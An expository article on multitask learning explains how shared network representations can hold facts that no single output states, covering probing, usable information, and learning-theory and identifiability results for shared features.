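# How shared representations from multitask training create knowledge that no single output reveals

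## What it means for a network to hold a fact that no output states

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the list before it. Engineers often train one network to answer several questions about the same input, which is called multitask learning. A driving network, for example, may receive an image of the road and give the steering angle, the position of the road's left edge and the number of lanes. Usually all the answers are computed from the same internal layer, and that layer can contain facts about the road that do not appear in any single answer.

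Researchers use "knows" and "represents" loosely for three different claims about a network and a fact that no output states. The first is that someone could work out the fact from the network's internal numbers. The second is that the network depends on the fact to produce its answers. The third is that those answers don't reveal the fact. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

### One representation and many heads

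The network turns an input x into a shared representation h(x), the vector of hidden activations it uses for all its tasks. Each task t has a head f_t, a small final part of the network with its own weights (often a single linear layer), which computes the answer f_t(h(x)). Training adds the errors of all the tasks into one loss, L = Σ_t L_t. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how to change each internal number to lower the loss, then gives the shared layer the sum of the tasks' gradients, so every task shapes h: ∂L/∂h = Σ_t ∂L_t/∂h.

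The classic account of this design is Rich Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). In one experiment, a network with sixteen hidden units and nine outputs learned to steer from simulated road images. Its steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best network he trained on steering alone. The gain disappeared when he shuffled the labels of the eight extra tasks among the images, so it came from the information in those labels, not from having more outputs. In another experiment, he trained one network on 120 artificial tasks built from six variables, then measured which hidden units each output relied on. Outputs for related tasks shared units more often than outputs for unrelated tasks, although no label marked which tasks were related.

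Caruana's earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, attributes the benefit to five mechanisms, all of which result from summing gradients at the hidden layer. When two tasks share a feature but have independent noise in their labels, training on both averages out the noise. When two tasks depend on the feature in different examples, each provides a training signal where the other doesn't. A better signal about the feature also makes it easier to find which inputs matter for it. A task for which the feature is hard to learn can "eavesdrop" by using the feature once an easier task has caused the network to form it. When each task has several solutions, training tends to settle on representations that suit more than one task.

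A language model also learns many tasks, because the text it trains on contains them, even though it has one output layer and is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the notation of *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the body of the model maps the text so far to a hidden state h, a matrix W with one row per token turns h into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p = softmax(Wh). Predicting the next word after a French sentence and the words "in English" is translation, and predicting it after a passage and a question is reading comprehension. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues described a general system as one that estimates p(output | input, task), where the task itself can be given as words in the input. GPT-2 was trained only on web pages.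 On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the set's roughly 127,000 training examples.

In a language model, a kind of question plays the role of a head. The answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, depends on the difference between the scores for the two words, (w_yes − w_no)·h, so the vector w_yes − w_no acts as the head. The analogy is imperfect because the wording of the question also changes h where the answer is produced, whereas in Caruana's network h is the same for all tasks. But these models process text from left to right, and each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The states over a passage therefore exist before the question does and have to serve whatever question follows. *Sample Complexity and Representation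 Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) makes the same point about a transformer constructed to infer its task from the input, which has to encode everything relevant to any of the possible tasks because it doesn't know the task in advance. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a model can meet it by keeping the words of the passage accessible and doing most of the computation after the question arrives.

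The size of the vocabulary also helps. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (2022) treats next-word prediction as a single task with about 30,000 classes, and shows that sufficiently varied classes can substitute for the varied tasks in multitask theory.

### Facts that take two outputs to settle

Caruana's simplest example of two tasks that each supply information the other lacks is also the simplest example of a fact that no single output reveals. Let A and F each be 0 or 1, and let the two tasks be T = A OR F and T′ = NOT(A) OR F.

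| A | F | T = A OR F | T′ = NOT(A) OR F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A is 1, T is 1 whatever F is, so a network learning only T gets no training signal about F from those examples. Caruana calls the network "blocked" there. T′ is uninformative about F only when A is 0, so a network learning both tasks gets a signal about F from every example. When F is hard to learn, such as the parity of many input bits, Caruana's experiments indicated that backpropagation learns it better from both tasks than from one.

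The table also shows that F = T AND T′, since both outputs are 1 in exactly the rows where F is 1. To measure how much information each output carries about F, suppose that A and F are independent fair coins, so F starts with one bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the time T is 0, and F must be 0. The other three quarters of the time T is 1, and F is 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits, so T carries about 0.31 bits about F. By symmetry, T′ carries the same amount. Together they carry the full 1 bit, which is more than the sum of what each carries alone.

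Two outputs can together determine F even when neither alone reveals anything about it. This happens if the tasks are instead T = A and T′ = A XOR F, where XOR gives 1 when its two arguments differ. T is then independent of F, and so is T′, because it is a fair coin whether F is 0 or 1. But F = T XOR T′, so anyone who has both outputs can compute F exactly, while someone auditing them one at a time would find no trace of it.

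This arithmetic does not prove that the network forms an internal unit for F. The network might compute T and T′ without any shared steps. Theorems and experiments are needed to determine whether training on many tasks forces a common representation.

Suppose the shared representation h has three coordinates, and two linear heads have the weight vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The outputs are then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. Neither output alone determines h₁. For example, y₁ = 5 is compatible with h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, or with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and have equal variance, each output alone accounts for half the variance of h₁. But half the sum of the outputs is exactly h₁. The third coordinate has weight zero in both heads, so changing h₃ changes neither output.

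The span of the head vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, which here is the plane of the first two coordinates. A linear function of h can be computed from all the outputs together exactly when its direction lies in the span. The part of h at right angles to the span has no effect on any output, and training does not act on it directly. With linear heads, the gradient at h is a weighted sum of the head vectors, so its third component here is always zero. Whatever h₃ contains came from the input, from the random starting weights, or as a side effect of changes that training on the tasks made to earlier layers.

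In a language model, the span depends on which outputs are counted. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 rows in W and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the rows can cover every direction of h. A multiple-choice question with four options uses only four of those rows, and the options' relative scores depend on just three directions. The rest of the final hidden state, like h₃, has no effect on those relative scores.

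### Joint, intermediate and unused facts

A joint fact is one that several outputs determine together but none determines alone, like F in both logical examples and h₁ in the linear one. Suppose a cashier tells one customer that a coffee and a cake cost £7 together, and tells another that the cake costs £1 more than the coffee. The cashier has told neither customer that the coffee costs £3, but they can work it out by combining what they were told.

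An intermediate fact is one that the network uses to compute its outputs but that nobody could recover from those outputs, even combined. For example, a cashier might add up a basket and use the total to answer whether a £20 note covers it and whether it passes the £10 needed for free parking. Someone who hears only that both answers are yes knows that the total is between £10 and £20, but not what it is.

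The cashier may also have noticed that the customer is wearing a red scarf, but no answer depends on it. This is an unused fact, one that can be read from the representation but would not change any output if it were different.

These boundaries depend on the set of outputs and on how much of each output an observer sees. Answers to enough further questions about the basket would determine the total and make it a joint fact. Before a model picks "yes" over "no", it computes a score for each. The difference between the scores, called the output margin, measures how close the decision was. An observer who sees the margins can recover more than one who sees only the words.

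*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a related test for a "world model", a simplified description of the world that some simple function can compute from a network's activations. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute it from the raw input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. F is the same fact in Caruana's example and the XOR example, and the outputs determine it completely in both, but the test classifies it differently if the simple functions are linear. In Caruana's example, the outputs are never both 0, and F equals T + T′ − 1 for the three pairs that occur, so F would not count as emergent. In the XOR example, all four pairs occur and no linear function of them gives F, so it would count as emergent.

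### Probes and the power of the reader

Researchers usually read hidden activations with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from h(x) while the network's own weights stay frozen. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the property is decodable from the representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Most probes are linear, which looks arbitrary, since one could instead ask how much information h contains about F in total.

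Mutual information measures how much knowing h exactly reduces uncertainty about F, but it is little help here. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the word vectors of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence does. Their proof assumes only that different sentences never produce the same vectors. The vectors then determine the sentence, and therefore everything that the sentence determines.

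Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the corresponding property for the transformers behind current language models. Under standard random initialisation and any finite amount of gradient training, two different prompts lead to different final hidden states with probability one. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm that recovered twenty-token prompts from the hidden states of a small GPT-2 without error. They concluded that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

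But the theorem also holds at initialisation. Measured by mutual information, a network with random weights already contains every fact that its prompt determines, and training can't add any. If a language model's full list of next-token scores determines h, then by this measure the scores also contain every fact in h, and there is no distinction between internal and reported facts.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repaired the notion by making information relative to a reader. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in cipher. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, and it is worthless to a reader who cannot. They therefore fix a family V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size.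 H_V(F | h) is the smallest average error, measured as negative log-probability, that any rule in V achieves when it predicts F from h. H_V(F) is the smallest error achievable without h. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | h).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed error variance, it is proportional to the share of variance explained. Adding rules to V never increases the prediction error.

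Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Let F be the parity of ten random bits. A linear classifier that sees the raw bits does no better than guessing F, because F is uncorrelated with each bit, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose a trained network has a hidden unit equal to F. The same classifier applied to the hidden layer can predict F exactly, so the usable information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both places, so only usable information reflects what the network did to extract F.

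Applying the same measure to the outputs makes the idea of an unreported fact precise. For a reader with abilities V, F is decodable when I_V(h → F) is high, and no single output reveals it when I_V(y_t → F) is low for every task t. If the usable information stays low even when the reader has all the outputs, then F is more than a joint fact for that reader. In the XOR example, this is true for a linear reader but not for one that can compute XOR.

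The drawback is that someone has to choose V. Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the best-performing probe available, however complex, and they are right if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But a strong enough probe can compute the fact itself, so its success is then weak evidence that the network has computed it. Researchers address this by keeping probes simple and running controls.

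### Decodable, used and stated

Whatever V is chosen, finding a fact with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues describe a logically possible case in which a representation has two parts, one of which holds a perfect model of the world, but the later layers use only the other. To establish use, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the part of h that carries the fact and checking whether the outputs change with it.

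This split occurs in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one such network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers trained the same design on ordinary data but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. These results fit the geometry above, in which information from the input can remain along a direction that the output doesn't use.

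Language models also show a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%. Conversely, in vision transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet transplanting those activations from one image to another changed the answer. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a fact.

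"Stated" is the easiest of the three to test, because one can ask the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify queries by the capabilities they call for, along three axes, and trained probes to predict the same labels from its hidden states. The probes got all three labels right for 94% of queries, compared with 68% for the model's own answers. The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled training data while the model saw four examples in its prompt. Some of the gap may also come from the model's uncertainty about what the labels mean.

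Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured all three properties at the same point in the same models. They played recorded speech to five language models that accept audio and asked whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Across two collections of recordings, the models answered correctly 47% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer position reached 75%. For Microsoft's Phi-4-MM on one collection, the model scored 28% and the probe 72%. Part of the gap arose in the last step, where a consistent bias toward certain options distorted the choice. But even the best linear rule applied to Phi-4-MM's four option scores reached only 35%, so most of the emotion information that the probe found was missing from those scores.

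Peng and Nuchged then looked outside the span of the four option rows, in an intermediate layer of each model. For Phi-4-MM, three directions chosen there decoded emotion at 67% on the same recordings, against 34% for the three directions that set the options' relative scores. To test whether the models used this information, they took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions, and swapped one part of the hidden state between them. Swapping the part inside the span changed the answer more often than a random swap of equal size, by 2 to 36 percentage points depending on the model and collection. Swapping the selected directions outside the span never added more than about 2 points over a random swap. Emotion could therefore be decoded from those directions, but the models mostly did not state it in their answers and, as far as a swap of four directions can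 show, made almost no use of it.

The span describes exactly what the last layer can express, but information outside the span at an earlier layer can still affect the output because later computation can move it inside. In one model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, the same kind of swap had its largest effect in the middle of the network, where directions outside the span influenced the answer as much as those inside it. Swapping in an emotion there raised the final score of the matching option, but usually by too little to change which option came first.

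## What learning theory guarantees about a representation shared by many tasks

Probes and swaps examine one trained network at a time. Learning theorists have studied the more general case in which many tasks depend on the same few features of the input. They ask how many labelled examples a learner needs to find those features, and what else it can then predict from them. The answers matter for unreported facts because a fact that is not the target of any task can still be a simple function of the features the tasks depend on.

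Below, T is the number of training tasks, n is the number of labelled examples for each training task, and m is the number of labelled examples for a new task. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the shared representation h(x) is a list of k numbers, with k usually much smaller than d.

### Why pooling makes the shared part cheaper

Suppose that d = 100 and that each of 100 tasks is to predict some weighted sum of the inputs. A learner that treats the tasks separately has to estimate 100 weights for each task, or 10,000 in all. If every task depends on the input only through the same two weighted sums, so that k = 2, a learner that shares these sums across tasks needs 200 weights to define them and two more per task to combine them. That makes 400 weights in all, or four per task instead of 100. Every example from every task helps to estimate the 200 shared weights, so each task needs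 to supply only a small part of the data for them.

Baxter (2011, first published in 2000) proved a general version of this saving in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. He assumed that tasks come from an "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, each task might be to tell one character from all the others, and removing small rotations and shifts from the image would help with every task. The learner draws T tasks from the environment and n examples of each, then looks for features that give a low average error across the tasks when each task uses its best head. Baxter proved that if T and n are large enough, features that work well for the training tasks will also work well, on average, for new tasks from the same environment. He cites an experiment in which a measure of similarity trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for 2,600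 characters that were not in the training set.

For features computed by a neural network, he found that the number of examples needed per task is proportional to a + b/T, where T is the number of tasks. The term a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets the learner chooses from. If a = 10 and b = 10,000, a single task needs about 10,010 examples, ignoring constants. With 100 tasks, each needs 110, and with 10,000 tasks, each needs 11. The number of tasks required for the features to carry over to new tasks grows in proportion to b.

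This guarantee concerns the average over the environment, so individual tasks can still have high error. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound the share of such tasks. If the best heads have an average error of 1%, at most a tenth of tasks can have a best error of 10% or more. Predicting an unreported fact could be one of those tasks, or could lie outside the environment.

### From the training tasks to a new one

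*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best available representation and heads. For T training tasks with n examples each, the bound on those tasks has a term for learning the representation, typically of order 1/√(nT), and a term of order 1/√n for learning the heads. A third term, usually small, depends on how confident one wants to be that the bound holds. As the number of tasks grows, the representation term approaches zero even if each task has few examples.

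For a new task, the representation's term shrinks only as 1/√T, so extra examples of the old tasks don't reduce it. Maurer and colleagues explain this with an extreme environment in which every task consists of one input with one label, so all examples of a task are copies of the first. A learner with T such tasks therefore has at most T distinct data points, however large n is.

Their main example shows how large the benefit can be. Each task is to classify points on a sphere in d dimensions by which side of a plane they fall on, and the directions that define the planes all lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. If d is large and n is a tenth of d, any algorithm that learns one task at a time and treats all directions alike will, with high probability, misclassify at least about 30% of points. For joint learning, the effect of d on the bound disappears as T grows, and n only has to be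 much larger than k. If the inputs already vary in only about k directions, the advantage is smaller, and Maurer and colleagues conclude that multitask learning is not worth the extra computation.

The 1/√T rate is a poor fit for networks trained on a modest number of tasks with a great deal of data for each. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, improved it by dropping the assumption that tasks are random draws from an environment. They required instead that the heads of the training tasks cover every direction of the shared representation about equally. For a linear representation, the excess error on a new task is then of order

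dk/(nT) + k/m,

compared with d/m for a learner that starts from scratch. The first term now contains nT, the total number of training examples, so all of the data helps.

The training inputs also have to vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. If a driving network trains only on images of dry roads, for instance, adding more tasks about the same images can't teach it how wet roads look.

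Du and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, any method that limits the complexity of the representation and predicts the training tasks well must also do well on the new task, because it can only succeed by finding a good representation. They proved a similar result for wide two-layer networks, where a penalty on large weights limits complexity instead of a small number of hidden units. They also note that their results hold for one problem with many classes, such as next-word prediction, although they use squared error rather than the loss used to train language models.

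### The task diversity condition

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the analysis to general heads and losses. Let H be the set of representations that the learner can choose from and F the set of possible heads. C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of these sets, for example by their dimension or by a limit on the size of their weights. Learning the shared part from T tasks takes a total number of examples of order

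C(H) + T·C(F),

even though no label ever gives the value of the representation itself. A new task then needs only about C(F) examples, whereas learning it alone would take about C(H) + C(F).

Suppose that C(H) is 1,000,000, C(F) is 100 and there are 1,000 tasks. Learning the tasks together takes 1,100,000 examples, or 1,100 per task. A new task then needs about 100 more, compared with 1,000,100 if the learner starts from scratch. These figures ignore constants and the desired accuracy. Sharing reduces the number of examples because the learner learns the large shared part only once, and each further task adds only a head to learn.

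The bound on the new task's excess error is, up to constants and logarithms,

(1/ν) · √((C(H) + T·C(F)) / (nT)) + √(C(F)/m).

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) measures task diversity. To define it, let h\* be the true representation that generates the labels, and let h′ be any alternative in H. Take a training task, fit the best possible head to h′, and record how much worse it predicts than the true head on h\*. The average of this shortfall over all the training tasks is d_avg(h′; h\*). Now consider every new task one might want to solve, and find the one on which h′ has the largest shortfall. That shortfall is d_worst(h′; h\*). The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every h′ in H satisfies

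d_worst(h′; h\*) ≤ d_avg(h′; h\*)/ν + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. In words, a representation that works for the training tasks can't fail badly on any of the new ones. If ν is close to zero, the condition permits a large failure on a new task even when the average shortfall in training is small.

The first step of the proof is that, with enough training data, the learned representation has a small d_avg. Diversity then turns this into a bound on d_worst, which limits how much an imperfect representation can increase the error on a new task. Fitting the new head from m examples adds the last term of the error bound.

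When the heads are linear and head t has weight vector w_t, ν is, up to a constant factor, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/T) Σ_t w_t w_tᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the heads together use the direction they use least. It is positive exactly when the weight vectors span the whole representation space.

### The weakest direction sets the rate

Real collections of tasks rarely rely on every feature equally. A thousand tasks may depend on one feature and only a handful on another. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) works out how much harder this unevenness makes learning.

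In their model, the expected answer to task t is g(β_t·x). The vector β_t holds the task's d weights, and g is a fixed function, which is the identity for linear regression and can be an S-shaped curve for yes-or-no tasks. Together the vectors β_t span a k-dimensional subspace V, and this is what the learner has to find. The task covariance is

Σ_β = (1/T) Σ_t β_t β_tᵀ,

and its nonzero eigenvalues are λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_k. The last of these, λ_k, measures how strongly the tasks use the weakest direction in V. Cai and colleagues measure error by the sine of the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 means that the estimate has missed at least one direction completely.

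For linear regression, their method starts by fitting each task separately, which gives T noisy weight vectors. It rescales these vectors so that, on average, the noise is equally large in every direction. It then stacks them into a matrix, keeps the k strongest directions and undoes the rescaling. The error is at most of order

√(d/(λ_k n T)) + √(d/(λ_k² n² T)),

up to a maximum of 1. The first term comes from the interaction of signal and noise. The second comes from the noise alone, and it is the larger of the two when nλ_k is below 1. For linear regression and yes-or-no classification, Cai and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, within certain ranges of d, k, n and T. The largest eigenvalue doesn't appear, so making an already common direction more common doesn't improve the rate.

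The rescaling matters because, when inputs are correlated, the errors in the separate fits can tilt in the same direction for every task, and adding tasks doesn't average the tilt away. In a simulation with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per task, Cai and colleagues pooled up to 204,800 tasks. The error levelled off at about 0.20 without rescaling but fell to 0.005 with it.

Their example of an uneven collection has T − 1 tasks whose weights lie along one direction, e₁, and one task whose weights lie along another, e₂. The eigenvalues are λ₁ = 1 − 1/T and λ₂ = 1/T. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and T = 100, λ₂ is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the first term is √(100/(0.01 × 10,000 × 100)) = 0.1 and the second is 0.01, for a total of 0.11. If 50 tasks lie along each direction instead, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the total is about 0.014. With the same amount of data, the subspace error is therefore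 nearly eight times smaller when the tasks are split evenly. Earlier upper bounds, which had an extra factor of √(λ₁/λ_k) in the first term, reach 1 for the uneven collection and so guarantee nothing.

Fitting the rare task alone would also give 0.1, since √(d/n) = √(100/10,000). The other 99 tasks therefore don't help with e₂, and adding more of them makes the bound worse. With 10,000 tasks, still only one of them along e₂, both terms equal 0.1 and the total is 0.2. The method has no information about which task contains the rare direction, so every extra task adds noise that can obscure it.

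These figures are only upper bounds. The proof that the regression rate is the best possible requires k to grow at least in proportion to log T, so it doesn't cover a fixed k = 2. Simulations still support the general pattern. In one with yes-or-no tasks, Cai and colleagues varied the two eigenvalues separately. Raising λ₁ made little difference after an initial improvement, but raising λ₂ from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the error substantially.

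### Reading a new fact with a new head

Suppose that an unreported fact is a weighted sum β·x, that β lies in V, and that no training task asked for it. Someone collects m examples labelled with the fact, keeps the learned subspace fixed, and fits a new head with k weights by least squares. For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, Cai and colleagues show that the expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most a constant times

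σ² · k/m + ‖β‖² · s².

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, ‖β‖ is the length of β, and s is the subspace error. A learner without the subspace has to fit all d weights, which gives an error of order d/m. The table shows both learners' errors for the example above, with σ² and ‖β‖ set to 1 and constants ignored. On this scale, always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

| Labelled examples of the new fact | From scratch | New head after uneven tasks | New head after even tasks |
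|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |

With 20 labels, a learner that starts from scratch has fewer examples than weights and can't do anything useful, whereas the new head already makes fairly accurate predictions. After training on even tasks, 200 labels for the new head are as useful as about 9,800 for a learner that starts from scratch. More labels for the new fact don't correct errors in the subspace, so their benefit is limited. After training on uneven tasks, the new head's bound can't fall below 0.012. Starting from scratch becomes better beyond about 8,100 labels after uneven tasks, and at almost half a million after even tasks.

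The bound uses the largest angle for every fact, so it is pessimistic for some of them. In the uneven collection, 99 tasks give information about e₁, so a fact along e₁ should be easier to read than the table indicates, while a fact along e₂ is the difficult case.

When the heads are linear and diverse, they span the whole representation, so the unreported facts the guarantee covers are joint facts, which an observer could already compute from all T exact outputs. The new head only makes them available directly.

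T yes-or-no answers about an input typically restrict β·x only to a range, as the cashier's two answers did for the basket. Cai and colleagues show that a learner can still recover V from yes-or-no labels alone by combining many inputs. Projecting a single input onto V then gives k numbers, from which a new head can estimate β·x itself. In this setting, the representation holds an intermediate fact even though it was trained only on coarse answers.

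### Where the guarantees stop

If no training task depends on some component of h\*, the labels contain no information about it. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that the learner then can't distinguish that component from the corresponding one in a false representation, and that transfer to a task that needs it will fail. In the example above, if the one task along e₂ is removed, the learner can't find e₂, however many examples it has of the other 99 tasks.

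A probe may still find that an unused fact has survived in a layer, as tense did in the networks trained only on past-tense sentences. But the theory gives no reason to expect this, and finding the fact is not evidence that the tasks taught it.

The bounds also concern prediction error, not what the layer contains. Both d_avg and d_worst compare losses, so two representations that support equally good heads are at distance zero, even if one has separate units for speed and lane position and the other spreads both over all its units. The distances also don't penalise extra content. A layer with the right features and a thousand irrelevant ones can score as well as a layer with only the right features, provided H includes both layers. Proving that a network must represent particular hidden variables requires a different kind of result, an identification theorem.

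The savings also depend on limiting the representation's complexity. With 100 linear tasks and 100 hidden units, a network could give each task its own unit, share nothing, and still fit all the training labels. The savings appear when the representation has fewer dimensions than there are tasks, or when a penalty on the weights has a similar effect. For a very large network, C(H) may be so large that the bound is too loose to be useful, even if the network learns a good representation.

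Other assumptions are hard to check in practice. Cai and colleagues assume that the tasks share exactly one subspace, that the learner knows k, and that every task has the same number of examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true representation belongs to H and that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. Someone also has to supply correct labels for the new fact. When the labels are few or cover only easy cases, two readouts may fit them equally well, and these bounds don't help choose between them.

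Finally, most of the theorems describe a learner that finds the representation and heads with the lowest possible training loss or, for Cai and colleagues, uses a purpose-built calculation. They don't show that gradient descent, the method engineers use, reaches such a solution.

### What gradient descent learns in a two-layer network

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that multitask training can learn a shared representation in one nonlinear case. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes it on unchanged when it is positive. Each input to the network is a random list of d numbers. The labels depend on k hidden variables, each of which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. Each task's yes-or-no label is some function of these k signs.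 The network is trained on the inputs and labels, but not the signs.

Their diversity condition is that, for any two different patterns of signs, a randomly chosen task gives both the same label exactly half the time. Parity tasks satisfy this condition. Each is defined by a random subset of the k signs and labels a pattern by whether that subset contains an even or odd number of minuses.

Training starts with all heads at zero. One step of gradient descent updates the heads, and a second updates the hidden layer they share. After the first step, each task's head is proportional to the average of the hidden activations, with each input's activations weighted by its label on that task. Collins and colleagues substituted these heads into the loss and found that it falls when two inputs that get the same label on most tasks also have similar activations.

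Two inputs with the same k signs get the same label on every task. If their signs differ, they agree on half the tasks and disagree on the other half, so their contributions cancel. The second gradient step therefore brings together only inputs that share all their hidden signs, and the hidden layer's weights keep the directions that determine those signs and lose nearly everything in the others. The information that identifies the hidden variables comes from the pattern of agreement across tasks, not from any individual label.

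The guarantee requires more than 2²ᵏ·d·k tasks, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 32 and k = 3, this comes to about 6,100. Collins and colleagues simulated networks of this size on parity tasks, varying the number of tasks while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The hidden layer came closer to the true subspace as the number of tasks increased, even though each task had fewer examples.

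They also proved that the learned layer can be used to learn new facts. One freezes it, adds a second hidden layer with random weights, and fits a linear head on top. This is enough to learn any yes-or-no function of the k signs, including functions that no training task used. One example is the XOR of two hidden variables, which a linear head on the signs alone could not compute. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on d, so irrelevant inputs don't increase it, but it grows roughly as the exponential of k⁵. For k = 3 the exponent is already 243, before constants, so the theorem shows how the number of labels scales but doesn't give a realistic estimate of it.

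Two negative results show what happens without training on many tasks. One concerns a representation that doesn't adapt to the tasks at all, such as a layer of random weights. Suppose a linear head has to compute the parity of k of the d input bits, and nobody knows in advance which k. A head that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Let B be the largest size allowed for the head's weights. To reduce the loss to 1 − ε for every possible choice of bits, the width of the representation times B² has to exceed ε² times the number of ways to choose k bits from d. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, there are about 166 million ways, so halving the loss requires the width times B² to exceed about 42 million. Allowing larger weights makes a narrower layer possible, but the head then needs more labels. Collins and colleagues describe this requirement as exponential in d, although for a fixed k it grows only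 as dᵏ.

The other result concerns a representation trained on unlimited examples of one parity task. A random parity task uses all k hidden variables with probability 1/2ᵏ. For k = 3, seven in eight tasks leave out at least one variable, and half of all tasks use at most one. If the training task uses at most one, the same calculation with d = 1,000 requires a value of about 125,000 to halve the loss on every parity task. This is much less than for random features, but it still grows with the square of d. Even unlimited examples of such a task contain no information about the variables it leaves out.

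## Theorems on when solving many tasks forces a network to represent the hidden variables

An identification theorem states that every network that solves certain tasks must represent the same hidden variables, up to a specified transformation. The transformation is there because a network might store a car's speed on a different scale, with the sign reversed, or spread over fifty units. The theorems differ in how much of this freedom they remove and what they assume to do so.

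Nearly all of these theorems assume that the network has already solved its tasks, so their conclusions depend on how many tasks there are, how they differ and what form their answers take, not on the number of training examples. Below, z is the list of k hidden variables behind an input x, and T is still the number of tasks.

### As many independent heads as hidden variables

Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, proved a result for tasks whose correct answers are weighted sums of k hidden variables, written as a vector z. Suppose a network computes a shared representation h(x), also with k numbers, and its linear heads give the correct answer to every task on every input. If k of the tasks have linearly independent weight vectors, meaning that none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others,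 then h(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A.

To prove this, let the rows of W be the true weight vectors of the k tasks, and let the rows of V be the network's head vectors for them. The network's answers are correct, so Vh(x) = Wz for every input. W has an inverse because its rows are independent, so z = W⁻¹Vh(x). V must also have an inverse, because otherwise the answers would vary in fewer than k directions. This last step requires the hidden variables to vary in all k directions across the data. If a car's speed were exactly twice its distance from the kerb in every training image, a network could solve all the tasks with a single number for both.

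For example, suppose the hidden variables are temperature a and humidity b, and the tasks are to compute a + b and a − b. A network could represent (a, b), (a + b, a − b) or (3a + b, 2b), with its heads adjusted to compute both tasks from whichever it uses. A linear probe can recover a and b from any of these representations.

As with any diverse set of linear heads, the k answers together determine the hidden variables z through z = W⁻¹y, where y is the list of answers and W is the matrix of head weights.

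The theorem also assumes that the representation has exactly k numbers, whereas engineers rarely know k and usually choose a much wider layer. With a wider layer, the equation Vh(x) = Wz still holds, so z is still a linear function of the layer. But the layer may no longer be a linear function of z, because it can hold anything in directions that the heads don't use.

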